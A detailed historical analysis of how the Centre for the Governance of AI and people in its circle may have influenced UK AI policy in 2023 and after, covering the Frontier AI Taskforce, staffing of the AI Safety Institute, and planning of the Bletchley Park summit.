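Matt Clifford had a better opportunity than anyone outside government to influence the change. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious scientific projects, and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses. Tech Monitor reported in March that he would chair the taskforce. In April the government said only that he would advise Sunak and Donelan on its development until it had found a chair, and he later became one of Sunak's two representatives for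 the summit. He was therefore advising the Prime Minister during the weeks in which the emphasis changed. He probably influenced the change, but his advice is not public, so it is unclear which way he pushed.

The evidence of influence is more explicit for Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student whom Donelan recruited to her department in April. In his first progress report for the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in the safety of the most advanced AI. This is better evidence than a similarity between documents. But Hogarth had a reason to be generous, since he was using the report to recruit more researchers like Rajkumar, and he did not name a decision that Rajkumar had changed.

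The independent think tanks are harder to connect with either decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to the government and the taskforce, but only in July. The institute argued that international agreements would probably not make AI safer without strong rules at home, a criticism of the order in which Sunak was doing things. In *What's the rush*, the law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells made the related complaint that most of the money and practical power had gone outside the existing regulatory system, although the White Paper depended on regulators that were already short of resources.

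The AI Council, which had asked for national capability in December, also came to an end. It held its last meeting on 21 June, three days after Hogarth's appointment, and the UK government published a notice of its closure on 7 July. Ministers said they would still draw on its former members' expertise. By the time the taskforce was hiring safety researchers, the council was gone and individuals with direct access to ministers had become the more important advisers.

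### What GovAI had said by then

There is no public evidence that GovAI advised ministers to create a taskforce before they announced one. Its known contacts with the government were the 2022 secondments on AI regulation and the evidence it submitted to the compute review that August, and GovAI did not propose such a body in the published evidence. Ritchie and colleagues do not mention any such advice, though they had every reason to if it had led to the taskforce. This is not conclusive, since a former secondee may be unable to discuss confidential advice. But they do discuss GovAI's research on regulating the most advanced models, which plays a role in their account only after Sunak announced the summit.

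GovAI's ideas may have reached the White Paper, however. In one passage, the government suggested monitoring the effects of large language models through the compute used to train them. It said compute was "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent, and that the law might one day require reports on models above a certain size. Heim and Anderljung had made almost the same argument to a government review seven months earlier.

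This is the closest match between GovAI's work and an official text before the taskforce was fully set up. It is not proof, because researchers at Cambridge and OpenAI were making the same argument, and because the match is with the White Paper, in which the government decided against any such rule for the time being.

The most detailed proposal GovAI published for British readers came in June, when the companies promised the government early access to their models. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone, argued that this promise would not be enough. It appeared on GovAI's blog with a note that the views were the authors' own. Whittlestone, who worked at CLTR, had already called with Heim, Anderljung and others for a voluntary trial of reporting large training runs, and the article set out what the trial would involve.

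They wanted to close what they called a "foresight gap". Officials could not foresee new AI abilities and had reacted to ChatGPT in a hurry. Public information was also becoming scarcer. OpenAI, for example, had declined to reveal how much compute it used for GPT-4. Under their plan, a company would send the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit in DSIT, a report on any model that exceeded some threshold of compute or general ability. The company would file the first version before training began, ideally at least a month before, and update it during training, before release and after it.

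The report would have two parts. In the first, the company would describe the model's purpose and give the results of all its tests, including tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or weapon design. In the second, it would state the number of calculations used in training and the number, type, location and suppliers of the chips. Officials could use the second part to estimate how quickly the technology was advancing, and the first to decide what to prepare for. For example, if early tests showed that an unfinished model was unusually good at finding software flaws, the security services could warn the operators of vulnerable systems before the public could use it.

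Early access alone would not give officials this. They could not yet run some of the tests themselves, would not learn how a developer had trained a model by using it, and would see the model only when it was finished. But a company chooses what goes into its report, so reporting and early access work best together, as Mulani and Whittlestone recognised.

They discussed two serious difficulties. Rival companies or criminals would want the reports, so only a few trusted officials should see the complete versions. And a company that expected trouble over a bad result might decide not to run the test. To prevent this, the government could promise limits on how it would use the information, perhaps including some protection from legal liability, but that protection could weaken the position of people the model later harmed. A voluntary scheme also leaves out any developer that refuses to take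 part, which may be the one officials most need to watch.

Mulani and Whittlestone had interviewed officials in several parts of the government, including the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Foreign Office and the competition regulator. They also listed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which Sunak had broken up in February, so either some of the interviews took place before the taskforce was announced or they used the department's old name. The interviews show that people in GovAI's circle could reach officials, but Mulani and Whittlestone were collecting information for a proposal, and there is no sign that they raised the idea of a taskforce.

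They preferred the Office for Artificial Intelligence as the home for their scheme, but mentioned the taskforce as an alternative. This was an odd choice at the time, because the taskforce had the money, the companies' promises and direct access to Sunak. The scheme would have been small, with one policy manager and two technical experts, whom the government might borrow from other organisations. They wrote that GovAI would be willing to take part in such secondments or help arrange them. The offer was more useful to Hogarth than to the office it was meant for, because when he arrived that month DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

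## June 2023 to February 2024: people who moved from GovAI's circle into government

Ian Hogarth had a little over four months to build a research team before the summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 the government had hired 23 technical researchers, and the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In three public progress reports, Hogarth named some of the people he hired and many who advised or worked with them. Only one of those named is known to have held a post at GovAI, but she became one of the institute's most senior people.

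### A start-up inside a ministry

The taskforce was legally part of DSIT, though Hogarth often called it a start-up inside government. Its money went through DSIT's accounts under the usual Treasury controls, and the department's ministers answered to Parliament for it. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had led Sunak's domestic private office. Before that he had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

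In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published on 7 September 2023, Hogarth said its mission was to build a team that could evaluate risk "at the frontier of AI". He wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The taskforce, previously called the Foundation Model Taskforce, took its new name the same day. The new name pointed it at the newest and most powerful systems, whereas "foundation model" also covers older ones.

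Until November, the taskforce still had the other two jobs ministers had given it in the spring, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the safety research then went to AISI and the rest stayed with DSIT. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the institute would be "a more permanent structure".

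The first advisory board had seven members. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, already Sunak's adviser, who was the board's vice-chair. No member specialised in how governments should regulate AI, GovAI's main subject.

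The Lords committee also asked DSIT about Hogarth's investments in AI companies. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, replied that the department had fully reviewed his potential conflicts of interest and agreed measures with him. The two had signed a statement setting these out, but the department would not publish it because it considered it commercially sensitive. Outsiders had to rely on a summary, much as with GovAI's handling of Dafoe's job at DeepMind.

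### Hiring against the companies

Hogarth admitted that the government could not match what AI companies paid. Instead, he offered a place on the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the most advanced models. The companies had promised access to those models, and the Prime Minister's data science team was helping with computing power. In October, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that its researchers would be able to use.

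He measured success by the total number of years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI. The total was 3 in June, when Nitarshan Rajkumar was the department's only such researcher. It had passed 50 by early September and was 150 by 30 October. In *AI Safety Institute*, the third report in the series, Hogarth (2024) gave a total of 168 for January.

These totals look generous. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers Hogarth reported in February, they averaged just over seven years each. Geoffrey Irving, whom he introduced in the same report as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had eight years in machine learning. Either the average recruit was nearly as experienced as Irving, or Hogarth defined the frontier broadly. The measure also gave him little reason to recruit from GovAI, since most of its researchers were social scientists and lawyers.

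The taskforce had 14 researchers, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The page shows no date, but the answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so the minister probably gave it between September and early November 2023. By May 2024 there were more than 30 researchers.

The first research director was Yarin Gal, who remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit. In October Hogarth added Leung and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and accountability. By February Krueger had returned to academic work, and Chowdhury had agreed with the institute to find other ways to collaborate. Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined Gal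 as research directors.

Hogarth also used outside organisations, which was quicker than hiring. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, helped the taskforce assess risks from the next generation of systems. The security company Trail of Bits studied how frontier AI might affect cybersecurity. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on ways for the public to help govern new technology, lent its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop tests of AI's effects on society.

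### Jade Leung

Leung has worked for GovAI, OpenAI and the British government. She was GovAI's head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud, a business news site. *Jade Leung*, her profile on GovAI's website, credits her with helping to found and lead the Centre. She finished her Oxford doctorate in 2019. *Jade Leung (engineer)*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry, gives her thesis title as "Who will govern artificial intelligence?", with a subtitle that refers to the politics of earlier technologies.

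According to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first as a governance and policy adviser and then as governance lead. Hogarth said she led its work on AGI governance, especially the regulation of frontier AI, international governance, and safety protocols for OpenAI's future models.

She had left her GovAI post about three years before she entered government, but she had worked with its researchers only months before. In 2023 she and 23 others wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, led by Anderljung, which considered licences for developers of the most capable models. She also co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, led by Shevlane. Both papers concerned questions that the taskforce was about to face.

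Hogarth announced Leung's recruitment on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. He called her an expert in safety protocols and the governance of frontier AI but did not state her job title or duties, though he did explain what Chowdhury would work on. According to her Wikipedia entry, Leung mainly led the institute's evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards hold. In February 2024, AISI's planned tests covered help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, effects on individuals and society, the ability to act without supervision, and the strength of a model's safeguards.

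Hogarth said she came from OpenAI and did not mention GovAI. This is the best evidence of why he wanted to recruit her, and it counts against treating her appointment as a GovAI placement. But he also urged his readers to read her doctoral thesis on "the hardest problems in AI governance", which she completed while working at GovAI, so he did value some of her work from those years.

By late October Sunak had announced the summit, Hogarth had chosen his advisory board and first partners, and the taskforce had its new name and was about to become an institute. Leung arrived too late to have had any part in those decisions as an official. She could have influenced them from OpenAI, but that would be OpenAI's link to the government more than GovAI's. She did shape the institute itself. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with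 "a leading role in establishing" it and with helping to build its technical research.

In the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, Hogarth announced that Leung, who has a doctorate in politics, was now chief technology officer. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, Prime Minister since the previous year, made her his adviser on AI. She succeeded Clifford and, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* described a wider job than testing models for danger, with an emphasis on unlocking the benefits of AI and preparing for its effects.

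On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would give up both full-time posts at the end of the month, for personal reasons. She would become vice-chair of the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a separate body from the taskforce Hogarth had led. She would also take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. She does not run the institute day to day. Its directors in late November were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

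GovAI's *Team* page still listed her as an affiliate that month, under the two titles she had given up in September. GovAI does not explain there what an affiliate does, and the label may be little more than a courtesy to a founder. But for about a year GovAI, which sends policy advice to the British government, listed the Prime Minister's AI adviser as an affiliate.

### Counting the names

The three progress reports name 22 people who worked for the taskforce or the institute, sat on the advisory board, or worked with them from a partner organisation. The count excludes ministers and people Hogarth only quoted, such as Sam Altman. The reports also name 14 partner organisations.

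| Report | People named for the first time | Partners named for the first time | Known GovAI post, fellowship or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jeff Alstott, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Matt Clifford, Matt Collins, Yarin Gal, Dan Hendrycks, Ian Hogarth, Saffron Huang, Ollie Ilott, Anne Keast-Butler, Heidy Khlaaf, David Krueger, Christopher Mouton, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Divya Siddarth, Helen Stokes-Lampard, Alex van Someren | ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, Collective Intelligence Project, RAND, Redwood Research, Trail of Bits | None found |
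| October 2023 | Rumman Chowdhury, Jade Leung | Advai, Apollo Research, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, OpenMined | Leung |
| February 2024 | Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield | FutureHouse, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs | None found |

One in 22 is fewer than GovAI's reputation in the field might suggest. The next table compares this with other backgrounds. Except in the GovAI row, it uses what Hogarth wrote about each person, so it omits any earlier jobs he didn't mention.

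| Background | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI post, fellowship or affiliation | Leung | 1 |
| Former employee of DeepMind | Irving | 1 |
| Former employee of OpenAI | Christiano, Irving, Khlaaf, Leung | 4 |
| University laboratory | Bengio, Gal, Krueger, Rajkumar, Summerfield | 5 |
| Civil service, intelligence or national security post | Collins, Ilott, Keast-Butler, van Someren | 4 |

Irving and Leung each appear twice. Nine people appear in none of the rows. Six of them worked for RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for AI Safety or Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, and the other three were Hogarth, Clifford and Stokes-Lampard.

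By this count, more of the named people came from OpenAI than from GovAI, with Leung counted for both. Most of the research leaders came from universities. The count of one for DeepMind is probably too low, because when Hogarth listed his researchers' former employers in September, he put DeepMind first, ahead of Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He did not list GovAI.

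The GovAI figure is also a lower bound. Only seven researchers were named, so at least 16 of the 23 the institute had taken on by February 2024 were anonymous. Almost all the policy staff were anonymous too, and GovAI's trainees would be more likely to join them than the research team. GovAI's team page lists current affiliates, so it would omit someone whose affiliation lapsed in 2022. A fuller list could raise the number, but it would be unlikely to make GovAI a main source of the research team, whose members needed machine-learning experience.

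A simple count also treats an adviser who attended occasional meetings the same as a chief technology officer. By May 2024 the institute had four named research leaders, Gal, Irving, Leung and Summerfield, and one of them, Leung, had come through GovAI. GovAI's connection to the institute looks much stronger by seniority than by headcount, but that depends on one person's career.

GovAI is not among the 14 partners, but Andrew Trask, who leads one of them, OpenMined, is now a GovAI affiliate. In 2023 he wrote a paper with Garfinkel and others on how privacy technology could help to govern AI. OpenMined builds software that lets outsiders study models and data under controlled access, which gave the taskforce a practical reason to choose it. Hogarth did not name Trask in the progress reports, and GovAI's list does not show when Trask became an affiliate.

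The Collective Intelligence Project seconded Siddarth to the taskforce, and there is no sign that GovAI ever employed her. She could be mistaken for GovAI staff because she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, including GovAI's Anderljung and Schuett. Co-writing the paper shows that she knew GovAI's arguments and was willing to sign them, but it gave GovAI no say over where she worked.

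### Staff on loan

In its report on 2023, GovAI wrote that it had given British policymakers extensive advice, including "a number of memos", and had supported DSIT "with implementation capacity through secondments". It did not publish who the secondees were, how many there were, when they served or what they did. Their work probably concerned the summit, the institute or both, since GovAI mentioned the secondments directly after describing them. "Implementation capacity" suggests organising and drafting more than research.

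These moves came after Anderljung's and Schuett's 2022 secondments, which predate DSIT. GovAI's staff profiles from May 2024 list that secondment and no later one for Anderljung, and for Schuett they list government advice only from before he joined GovAI.

Ben Clifford (not Matt Clifford) is the most likely of the known staff to have gone into government. He was a Research Scholar at GovAI. According to his GovAI profile, *Ben Clifford*, he "worked with the UK government" on both the summit and the institute while there. He was also project manager for the international scientific report on AI safety, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and Bengio chaired. AISI provided the report's secretariat, so he must have worked closely with officials. All of this fits a secondment, but GovAI does not use the word for him, and he could have done the work as an outside contributor.

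DSIT's records may also have been hard to search. In March 2025 an MP asked how many people the department had borrowed from Hakluyt, a consultancy. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the minister replied that individual business units arranged secondments and held the data, but that there had been none from Hakluyt since July 2024. A similar question about GovAI in 2023 might therefore have been answered with a number. It would be harder to answer now, since Burnham's government decided in 2026 to disband the department, as Computer Weekly reported.

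GovAI's statement is reasonably good evidence that the secondments took place, because officials at DSIT would have known if it was false, and GovAI wanted to go on working with them. It is much weaker evidence that the secondees mattered, because GovAI made it in an annual report meant partly for donors, where it also called itself "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute to the summit and the institute. Hogarth publicly welcomed two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project in September but never mentioned any from GovAI. GovAI's secondees may have been too junior to name, or may have worked in the summit team or on policy, outside the research staff he was keen to advertise.

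It is also unclear who paid the secondees. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, but did not say whether this included people working in DSIT. If it did, GovAI's donors were paying for some of the government's work on AI. If DSIT paid, the arrangement was closer to an ordinary temporary job.

### Former fellows and others who changed sides

GovAI's fellowships were the other possible route into the institute. GovAI wrote in the same report that former fellows had taken full-time jobs in government, "including at the UK AI Safety Institute". It gave no names or numbers, and the statement would be true if only one had joined the institute. GovAI would have trained these people briefly before the government employed them, so it had no more claim on their work than a university has on its graduates' work.

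The senior people who left GovAI in this period did not join the British government. GovAI recorded three departures of core staff between the start of 2023 and May 2024: Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke went to Anthropic, and Heim went to RAND. RAND was one of the taskforce's partners, but the taskforce had chosen it by September 2023, when Heim was still at GovAI. GovAI also reported on three of its first Research Scholars. One was leading a team at the think tank Demos, another was leading a programme at RAND, and the third had founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers.

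Some people moved from government to GovAI. Oliver Ritchie, who later wrote GovAI's history of British AI policy, had advised ministers at the Treasury before he became a Research Scholar. John Lidiard supported the institute's tests for misuse of AI as an official and then joined GovAI to work on British policy, according to GovAI's page *John Lidiard*. By the spring of 2026 the institute had about 100 employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. They came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, so GovAI could now benefit from hiring the institute's former staff.

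## June to November 2023: planning the Bletchley Park summit

On 7 June 2023 Sunak promised a global summit on AI safety for that autumn, without giving detailed aims. GovAI published its suggestions for the summit in July, and the government published its objectives in September. Much of what GovAI suggested later happened, but ministers or companies had announced some of it before GovAI wrote about the summit.

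### The organisers

On 10 August the government put Matt Clifford, who was already advising Sunak on AI, and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, in charge of the preparations. They were to rally political leaders, AI companies and experts, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), written the same day, listed the date, the invitations, the intended result and China's attendance as open questions. It was not even clear who in the government was responsible for the event.

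Both appointments were temporary. Clifford was to return to his company afterwards, and Black was on leave from the civil service for a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The permanent staff came from DSIT, where Emran Mian was director general for digital technologies. Clifford and Mian gave evidence to MPs on 8 November. The transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), describes the planning in detail, but both men had just organised the event and were unlikely to call it a failure. Clifford said he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, around the end of August.

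Formal consultation began in early September. Donelan met civil society groups, and in October the government held events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society. The summit's objectives were already public by then, so organisations that wanted to influence the agenda had to start earlier. GovAI did, as did the think tank CLTR, whose *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* describes a couple of months of conversations inside and outside government about what the summit should achieve.

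### From AI in general to frontier AI

In its June announcement, the UK government said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". By 10 August it was calling the event the first global AI safety summit to focus on those systems. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, narrowed the scope further to misuse, such as using AI to plan a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour does not match human intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

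Clifford explained the focus to MPs by pointing to the rising cost of training models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, or $600 million to $6 billion. More investment generally produced more capable models, but even their developers could not predict which abilities would appear. The government therefore wanted countries to meet before those models came out.

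The summit was a little broader than the introduction suggests. The first day included a discussion of risks from integrating AI into society, as well as sessions on misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* also lists a session on unpredictable "leaps" in ability. The taskforce presented early research at the discussions. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class.

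The government published five objectives on 4 September:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for continuing international cooperation
3. measures that individual organisations should take
4. areas for joint safety research, including the testing of models
5. examples of how safe development would let people use AI for good

### What GovAI suggested in July

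Garfinkel and Heim set out GovAI's public advice on the summit in a post, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* They wrote it after a small expert workshop that GovAI had held without government involvement, under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written after the summit, dates the post to 10 July, a month before Clifford and Black took charge. Garfinkel and Heim grouped the workshop's ideas into six kinds of outcome but did not present them as a consensus.

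GovAI's list of possible summit outcomes began with joint statements by states. At a minimum, governments could agree that extreme safety risks were a global priority, much as the heads of the leading AI companies had said about extinction on 30 May. On 1 November all 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Clifford told MPs that it was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what risks it poses and how countries might reduce them together. It covers harm to society as well as catastrophes, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with AI's help. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls it the summit's primary output and a "statement of intent". The declaration has no legal force, but it went further than the minimum GovAI had suggested.

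Garfinkel and Heim also hoped the summit would lay the groundwork for new international institutions, which could do research, build expert consensus, set standards or audit AI systems. Governments founded none at Bletchley. The closest they came was to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Bengio would chair it, participating countries would nominate experts, and a small secretariat would do the drafting. The report would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. Clifford said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and that the president of the European Commission had called for something similar.

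A third suggestion was that Britain could show off its own policies and encourage other states to copy them. GovAI's examples were a system for sharing information about models and testing them, plans for licensing, and guidance for AI companies on responsible release and scaling. Britain arrived with two of these but no licensing plan. The AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and a promise of the same level of funding until the end of the decade. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, gave companies guidance. Asked why there was no AI bill, Mian said the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

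Garfinkel and Heim wanted companies to make promises that competition would otherwise discourage. A company could promise to share more information with governments, spend a minimum share of its resources on safety, pause development after certain test results, or adopt a policy on how to scale up its models responsibly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies before the summit. On 2 November these seven, along with the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, agreed that governments should test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The summit did not set a common minimum for safety spending. According to the UK government, the participating states also planned to share test results when it was safe and to work towards common testing standards.

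The testing agreement was voluntary, and Clifford conceded that a company could walk away from it "tomorrow". The institute was not asking for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because it wanted to test models in the form the public would use. The UK government had recommended broader access in its own guide, published twelve days before Clifford spoke. It said outside testers should be able to retrain a model and, where possible, examine a version without its safeguards, since users might find ways around them.

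The last two suggestions were to raise awareness of the risks and to hold the summit every year. The government published a discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October, and the taskforce's demonstrations gave ministers examples. Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been satisfied with getting AI safety onto the international agenda. South Korea agreed to host a second summit after about six months, and France a third after about a year. The organisers made the first interval shorter than GovAI had suggested because they feared a year was too long to wait while the technology changed so quickly.

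The dates rule out GovAI's post as the origin of several of these results.

| Result | First public sign of the plan | Could the post have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 7 June, when the government promised work on a shared approach | Perhaps some of its content |
| Testing of models before release, 2 November | June, when companies promised the taskforce access | No |
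| AI Safety Institute, 26 October | March, with the taskforce; June, when safety became its main job | No |
| Company policies and the government's guide, 27 October | September, when Donelan asked companies for the policies | Yes |
| Scientific report, 2 November | 26 October, in a speech by Sunak | Yes |
| Further summits, 2 November | 4 September, in the second objective | Yes |

The September date for the companies' policies comes from the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A "yes" means only that the order of events allows for influence. Any host of a successful summit might think of holding another, and the IPCC was a familiar model for a scientific report. The guide is the strongest candidate for influence because Garfinkel and Heim had described a document of that kind and its intended readers.

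### Whether to invite China

Garfinkel and Heim gave more space to China than to any of the six outcomes. They reported that several workshop participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks on governing AI. The G7 and the OECD would leave China out by default, and the UN might be too slow. Controls on chip exports would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models, and one careless major power could threaten everyone else.

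They argued for inviting China at once because it would be more willing to adopt rules it had helped write. Its policy was also still flexible, and would become harder to influence as Beijing settled its own regulations. One participant disagreed, saying that China's presence could make the summit less productive because other governments might lose interest and some subjects would be hard to discuss openly. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings could partly address these problems.

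The organisers did something very close to that. China took part in all of the first day and signed the Declaration. On the second day it joined the ministers' session chaired by Donelan, which agreed to the scientific report. Meanwhile, Sunak chaired a separate session on testing, attended by the G7 and a few other partners, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia, but not China. Clifford denied that this reflected a quarrel. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's customers, and that testing a model for national security risks required a degree of trust that the two sides did not have.

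China's attendance was still publicly undecided a month after GovAI's post, so GovAI could have influenced the decision. But Clifford also said that he had worked extensively with the Chinese government during the summer, and that the organisers decided early to keep the first day inclusive. Diplomats would also have thought of limiting security discussions to allies without a think tank's suggestion. The post is good evidence that GovAI supported the approach the organisers chose, but only weak evidence that it influenced their choice.

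### Two ways to define the frontier

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung, Leung and 22 others, came out in the same month as the post. It defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. According to the summary in GovAI's annual report, such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and it is difficult to stop the abilities from spreading.

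The UK government defined the same term without mentioning danger. Its definition covered general-purpose models that can "perform a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the time. Officials wrote that they had built on definitions already used by companies and civil society. One company source was evidently the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the Forum reserved the term for models that surpass the best existing ones and can "perform a wide variety of tasks", the same phrase the government used.

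| Source | What makes a model frontier AI | Did GPT-4 count in October 2023? | Would GPT-4 count after much better models appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | It could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety | Only if it could be that dangerous | Yes, if it did before |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | It exceeds the best existing models | No, read literally | No |
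| UK government, autumn 2023 | It matches or exceeds the best existing models | Yes | No |

The government's wording is much closer to the companies' than to GovAI's, but officials added the word "match", which brought the models already on sale within the definition. This mattered because critics such as Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained that the term "frontier model" drew attention away from existing products.

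A capability test is easier to apply because officials can compare a new model's results with those of the current leading models. They do not have to prove that the new model is dangerous, which may be impossible before anyone has tested it. But as the leading models improve, older ones drop out of the definition even though they are no safer than before. A test based on danger avoids this problem, but it requires officials to judge how dangerous a model is before they can say whether the rules apply. The government's choice was convenient for a two-day discussion but would be less suitable for the licensing law that Anderljung and his co-authors had in mind.

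The government did consider danger when it set the summit's scope, which covered frontier AI and some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. In 2022, Heim and Anderljung had described a drug-discovery program that its developers turned into a search for poisons. That program would fall outside all three definitions of frontier AI but could fall within the summit's scope. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), leaves out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

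The government's reasons for concern about frontier AI were closer to GovAI's than its definition of the term was. In the introduction to the summit, officials wrote that even developers sometimes found new models' abilities hard to predict, and that a wide range of people could get hold of the models. Those are two of the three reasons in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But the companies were saying similar things, and Leung was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the paper. The government did not take the word "frontier" from the paper, because it had already used the word on 7 June.

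### Fifty statements and nine processes

In May 2023 Schuett and six GovAI colleagues published a survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They had invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The respondents rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On average they agreed with all 50, and five of the practices each had 98% support.

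| Practice that 98% supported | Where it appears in the government's guide |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks before release | Risk assessments before both development and release |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Tests for help with cyberattacks, deception and weapons |
| Audits by third parties | Independent testers, especially before release |
| Restrictions on how people use a model | Filters, identity checks and limits on suspicious users |
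| Red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would | Red teaming during training and after release |

All five are in the guide, but the match is less impressive than it looks. Agreement with all 50 statements suggests the invited experts already shared much of GovAI's outlook, or that most of the statements were hard to oppose. Some respondents worked for the companies in question. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, partly with outside contractors, before releasing it. The survey therefore included some practices that leading companies already followed or thought reasonable, and officials could have learned about these from the companies.

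The guide describes nine processes. Six correspond to promises leading companies made in July 2023, after talks with the White House. These cover testing, information sharing, security, the reporting of flaws, the labelling of AI-generated material and research on risks. The other three, which the government added, are preventing misuse, checking training data and "responsible capability scaling".

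Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as its models approach that level. For example, it might specify how much a model may help with a cyberattack before the company must strengthen its security. If a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training or releasing it. Anthropic published such a policy in September. GovAI's circle was already discussing the idea in July, when Garfinkel and Heim mentioned both scaling policies and pauses triggered by test results. But the workshop's participants are anonymous, and one of them may have brought the idea from a company or from the Alignment Research Center, which also worked on it.

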